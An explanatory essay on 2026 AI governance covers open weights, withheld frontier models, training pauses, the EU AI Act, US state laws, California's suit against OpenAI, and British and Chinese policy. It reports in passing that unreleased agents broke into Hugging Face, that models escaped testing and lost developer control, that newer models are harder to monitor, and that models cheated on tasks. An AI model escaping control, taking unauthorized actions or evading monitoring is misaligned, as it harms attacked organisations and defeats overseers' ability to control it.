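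Open weights also protect people from some social harms. Someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't have to show a company their conversations. Competition from free models lowers prices, and small organisations can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Safety researchers benefit too. AISI used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment on cheating, and Annamalai and colleagues tested three open families alongside Claude. If only a few companies held all the capable models, they would decide who could use or investigate AI.

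In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that the risk of an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what a criminal could already do with a search engine or another model. This standard supports limits on models with new dangerous abilities, but not on most others. A developer can therefore offer a model through its own service first, watch for serious misuse for several months, and publish the weights if it finds none. The first users would still get a head start, and months of supervised use without serious misuse cannot prove that nobody will misuse the model later.

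A developer can also remove dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably damage their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method also works only for knowledge that a developer can separate from useful knowledge, which would be hard for hacking because software's defenders and attackers need the same knowledge.

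### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release (The Next Web). In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, because it was confident in its new safeguards (Goldman, 2026). The delay gave Anthropic time to build protections against misuse. However, the company had also secretly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, a policy it reversed within a day of the launch. It still defended some disclosed restrictions on national security grounds, for example to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips (Fortune, 2026). A secret limit is especially harmful to outside researchers, who may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

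OpenAI paused some model work in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks in its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic then announced several measures in November, which some headlines ran together as a pause in releasing its next model:

- **Training:** It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
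- **Public release:** It paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- **Internal use:** It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **Waiting period:** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable.

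Amodei wrote in the essay announcing the training delay that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026)). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026)). An earlier reassignment also helped with social harms, because it sent about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

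The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay itself will postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, with a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One reason is that Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November. A waiting period should have a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait as AI took over more of Anthropic's research would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that automates nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five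 months.

These are uncertain estimates from a model of events that have not happened. They also measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives, not whether it will be safer. Six weeks could be valuable if they prevent theft of the weights, even if they barely slow progress. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, however, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically, that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Lifland wants to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

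Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Domestic competition also limits how long a company will wait on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

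Withholding a model from the public can leave its makers with an enormous advantage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. According to more than two dozen sources, people at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Under the first option, outsiders might get access only through narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

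Keeping a dangerous model inside a company prevents criminals from using it unless they steal it, but it doesn't prevent misalignment. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", while OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Withholding its best model also lets a company use it to build a better one while competitors, regulators and the public have nothing comparable. People who fear the concentration of power and people who fear loss of control therefore both have reason to object to keeping models internal.

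A waiting period reduces this conflict because it restricts the developer as well as its customers. But Anthropic's version covers only research that improves future models, so the company could still use a withheld model to design products or advise its executives. A broader rule would allow only safety testing until outside evaluators had examined the model.

Giving software companies early access to a model that finds security flaws lets them repair their products before criminals can attack them, but a small hospital may be just as exposed as a bank and much less likely to be invited. Where early access is necessary, developers could publish their criteria for choosing partners, reserve places for hospitals and for volunteers who maintain widely used software, and set a date for reviewing each restriction.

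### Questions to ask before adopting a measure

- Which past social harm would this have prevented, and which past technical failure?
- Who will see personal data that they could not see before, and when must they delete it?
- Can the people it targets avoid it more easily than ordinary users can?
- Who loses access, and can they appeal?
- Does it restrict the company that applies it as well as everyone else?
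- Would a narrower version, limited to the dangerous ability or the suspicious account, work nearly as well?
- What result would show that it had failed, and who outside the company will check?

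## How governments have divided the two in law and policy

The European Union deals with social harms and technical safety problems in one law, the AI Act of 2024. Most other governments have separate laws and agencies for each, and several have changed their approach since 2024. By December 2026, most rules on the strongest models remained, but legislators had postponed or narrowed the broadest rules against discrimination.

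### The EU AI Act

The strictest of the Act's three main sets of rules are outright bans, which mostly concern social harms. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine banned practices, including scoring people by their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work, and scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a face-recognition database. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025.

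"High-risk" uses are legal but carry conditions. They include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can borrow money. Developers must manage the risks, check their data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties address both sets of problems. The European Union lists bias, "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness among the risks they are meant to reduce.

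The remaining rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", normally those trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. It lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

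So even this shared law mostly puts technical safety in the rules for models and discrimination in the rules for uses. This division makes some sense, because whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends partly on how an employer uses it. But thousands of employers may build on the same biased model, and each would have to find the fault separately.

### The part that Europe delayed

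The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. It also moved the date for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for the bans and the rules for general-purpose models did not change.

The European Union gave the practical reason that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law, but without one it has to guess how much testing is enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

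Missing standards can't be the whole explanation. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the duties for those models went ahead with the code of practice as a substitute. This substitute was easier to arrange because few developers make such models and the Commission supervises them itself, whereas high-risk systems have many makers and users under 27 national governments.

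The other explanation is that European politicians wanted to reduce costs for business. Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they described the changes in terms of simplification and competitiveness. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. If so, the same argument will recur in 2027.

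The delay is indefinite for some products. If a company first sells a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new duties, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet them all. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant changes, even improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply, but only by August 2030. Before then, authorities could use such software on many parents like those whom Dutch officials wrongly accused of fraud.

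The amendment also strengthened some protections against social harms. It added the ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an outcry in January 2026 over sexualised images of women and children made by Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took effect on 2 December. Developers may also now process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when they cannot detect bias any other way, provided that they protect the data and delete it afterwards. This slightly reduces privacy to make discrimination easier to find.

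### Europe's first investigations

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

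The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that broke into other organisations' systems. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones affected Europe and what the companies have changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It has also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The Commission could still ask what the incidents reveal about similar models already on the market. If that is all it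 can do, Europe's main safety rules take effect too late to prevent the kind of accident that has worried people most in 2026.

The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which supporters including Stuart Russell ask the EU to develop its own ability to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, release a report with each new frontier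 model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

Under SB 53, California can punish a company for breaking its own safety plan, which gives companies a reason to promise less. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have violated the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty is small, at $1 million per violation, whereas a company with annual sales of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion.

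New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law covers ordinary discrimination, so a model that rejected every job applicant over 50 would not violate either.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, housing and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would have had to assess a system's effects, tell people about the system, and let them correct wrong data and appeal to a human. The law never took effect, because legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027.

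The replacement keeps notice, correction and human review but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. People can still challenge a decision afterwards, but companies no longer have to look for bias in advance. This is a serious loss, because individuals can rarely detect discrimination by themselves. If software rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men, someone has to compare the two groups to notice the difference. Each rejected woman sees only her own result, and most of these women would have been rejected even at the men's rate.

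| Measure | Main concern | What it requires | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Social harms | An end to nine practices | Yes |
| EU high-risk duties | Both | Risk management, bias checks, human oversight | No, mostly from December 2027 |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Mostly technical safety and misuse | Tests, incident reports, security | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A published safety plan, incident reports | Yes |
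| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Similar, with faster reports | No, from January 2027 |
| Colorado's replacement law | Social harms | Notice, correction, human review | No, from January 2027 |

### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. In the order he criticised Colorado's AI discrimination law by name, and in April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it.

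A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has not passed a general override of state laws. The midterm elections have made an override less likely. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

Trump has cut back federal work on both sets of problems. On his first day back in office he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but it still tests models for abilities such as hacking. Federal work on fairness has been cut back further. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. These include many cases of biased software.

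Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further on technical safety. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). They introduced it in September, and it has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Critics think the list of traits would cover existing systems, as Reason's title suggests. A ban also needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone builds a forbidden system, which is harder than identifying a database of scraped faces.

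### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines and calls the attack foreseeable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, then tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. Bonta makes the same argument about accountability as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, but applies it to a failure of technical safety.

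Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

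The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than modern AI. SB 53 may be of limited use here, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but the state would have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.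 For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order may matter more than the fine.

States also use consumer law against social harms. Boone reports that at least eight were already suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a consumer group, a child safety group and a group worried about advanced AI jointly sue five AI companies over loss-of-control incidents.

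Consumer law is useful because a court doesn't have to decide whether a harm is social or technical, but it has large gaps. A claim of deception is harder to make against a company that promised nothing, and courts usually act after the damage is done. Enforcement also needs expertise. Bonta had announced plans a year earlier to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

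### Britain's institute and the Manchester Compact

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would study crimes like fraud. The institute's original plans had included AI's effects on society.

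The change was narrower than the new name suggests. AISI has continued to study loss of control, and it has also investigated how chatbots influence political opinions and how many people turn to them for emotional support. The government specifically excluded bias. One explanation is that Britain was trying to please the Trump administration. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Another is that British regulators already enforce laws on discrimination and data protection, while nobody else in government had AISI's ability to test frontier models. The second explanation is less convincing because Parliament relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions later that year, though it kept people's right to contest them.

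AISI has no legal power to make companies submit their models. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced it in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), and Britain will promote it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Disclosure and independent checks could help with both social harms and technical safety problems, but the emphasis is on keeping humans in control of AI. The proposal is not yet binding, as Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

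### Summits, the scientific report and China

International summits moved in the opposite direction from AISI, with technical safety getting less attention over time. The first, in Britain in 2023, concentrated on extreme risks. At the Paris summit in 2025, the official declaration emphasised inclusive and sustainable AI, and Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. Much of the 2026 summit in New Delhi was about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries.

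The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write. It covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, grouped into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. The 2026 edition drops those sections but covers jobs and threats to human autonomy. A narrower scope leaves room to examine the evidence in more depth, and in 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel with a broader remit. But governments that rely on the 2026 report alone will learn much more about loss of control than about biased hiring software.

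China's rules address both sets of problems and also serve a third aim, political control. Its 2021 privacy law lets people object to some automated decisions but offers little protection from the state's own surveillance. Public chatbots must pass a security assessment that includes checks for forbidden political content. In November 2026 the government said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both are signs of growing official concern about technical safety, but neither is yet a binding rule.

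### Why broad discrimination rules were cut first

Governments tend to regulate technical safety through thresholds and tests. A law typically covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and requires developers to test them and report the results to the public or a regulator. For social harms, governments more often give the people affected individual rights, such as a right to an explanation, a correction or damages. This difference reflects the harms themselves, since a right of appeal can help a rejected job applicant but would be useless after human extinction. Both approaches leave some people without a remedy. Victims of a technical failure may have no claim under a law like SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce through penalties, and individual rights do little for people who never learn that software rejected them.

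When politics shifted after 2024, governments weakened broad duties to prevent discrimination the most. Colorado replaced its law, Europe delayed its high-risk rules, and Britain excluded bias from AISI's work. The European Commission also withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Protections against other social harms fared much better. Europe quickly banned AI that makes sexual images without consent, and Trump exempted child safety from his campaign against state AI laws.

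Cost is probably an important reason. Suppose a safety law costs each of 10 developers $5 million a year, while a discrimination law costs each of 100,000 employers $20,000. The safety law then costs $50 million in total and the discrimination law $2 billion, and every state legislator has employers in their district. SB 53 also requires little that the leading developers had not already promised to do. A more demanding safety bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and California's governor vetoed it in 2024 after strong opposition from industry. So the safety laws may have survived because they were weak, rather than because politicians care more about catastrophe than about discrimination.

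Partisan politics explains some of the rest. Discrimination divides American voters more than protecting children does, and Trump opposes rules on disparate impact whether or not they involve AI. But unfinished standards and worries about competitiveness better explain Europe's delay.

Defenders of the cuts can also point out that older laws already prohibit discrimination, whereas hardly any law dealt with catastrophic risk from AI before 2024. An amendment to Illinois's civil rights law, for example, has explicitly covered AI in employment since January 2026. The existing laws are a good reason not to duplicate rules, but they work poorly if nobody has to test the software or if the government stops bringing cases.

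The distraction hypothesis fits the record least well. The Trump administration attacked discrimination rules and also resisted strict safety rules, and the European officials who delayed the high-risk duties talked mostly about costs. Fear of superintelligence may have affected which topics AISI and the Bengio report covered, but there is little sign that it caused the changes to the laws.

New York's safety law and Colorado's narrower discrimination law both take effect on 1 January 2027. The number of investigators each state hires and the number of cases it brings will be better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its law.
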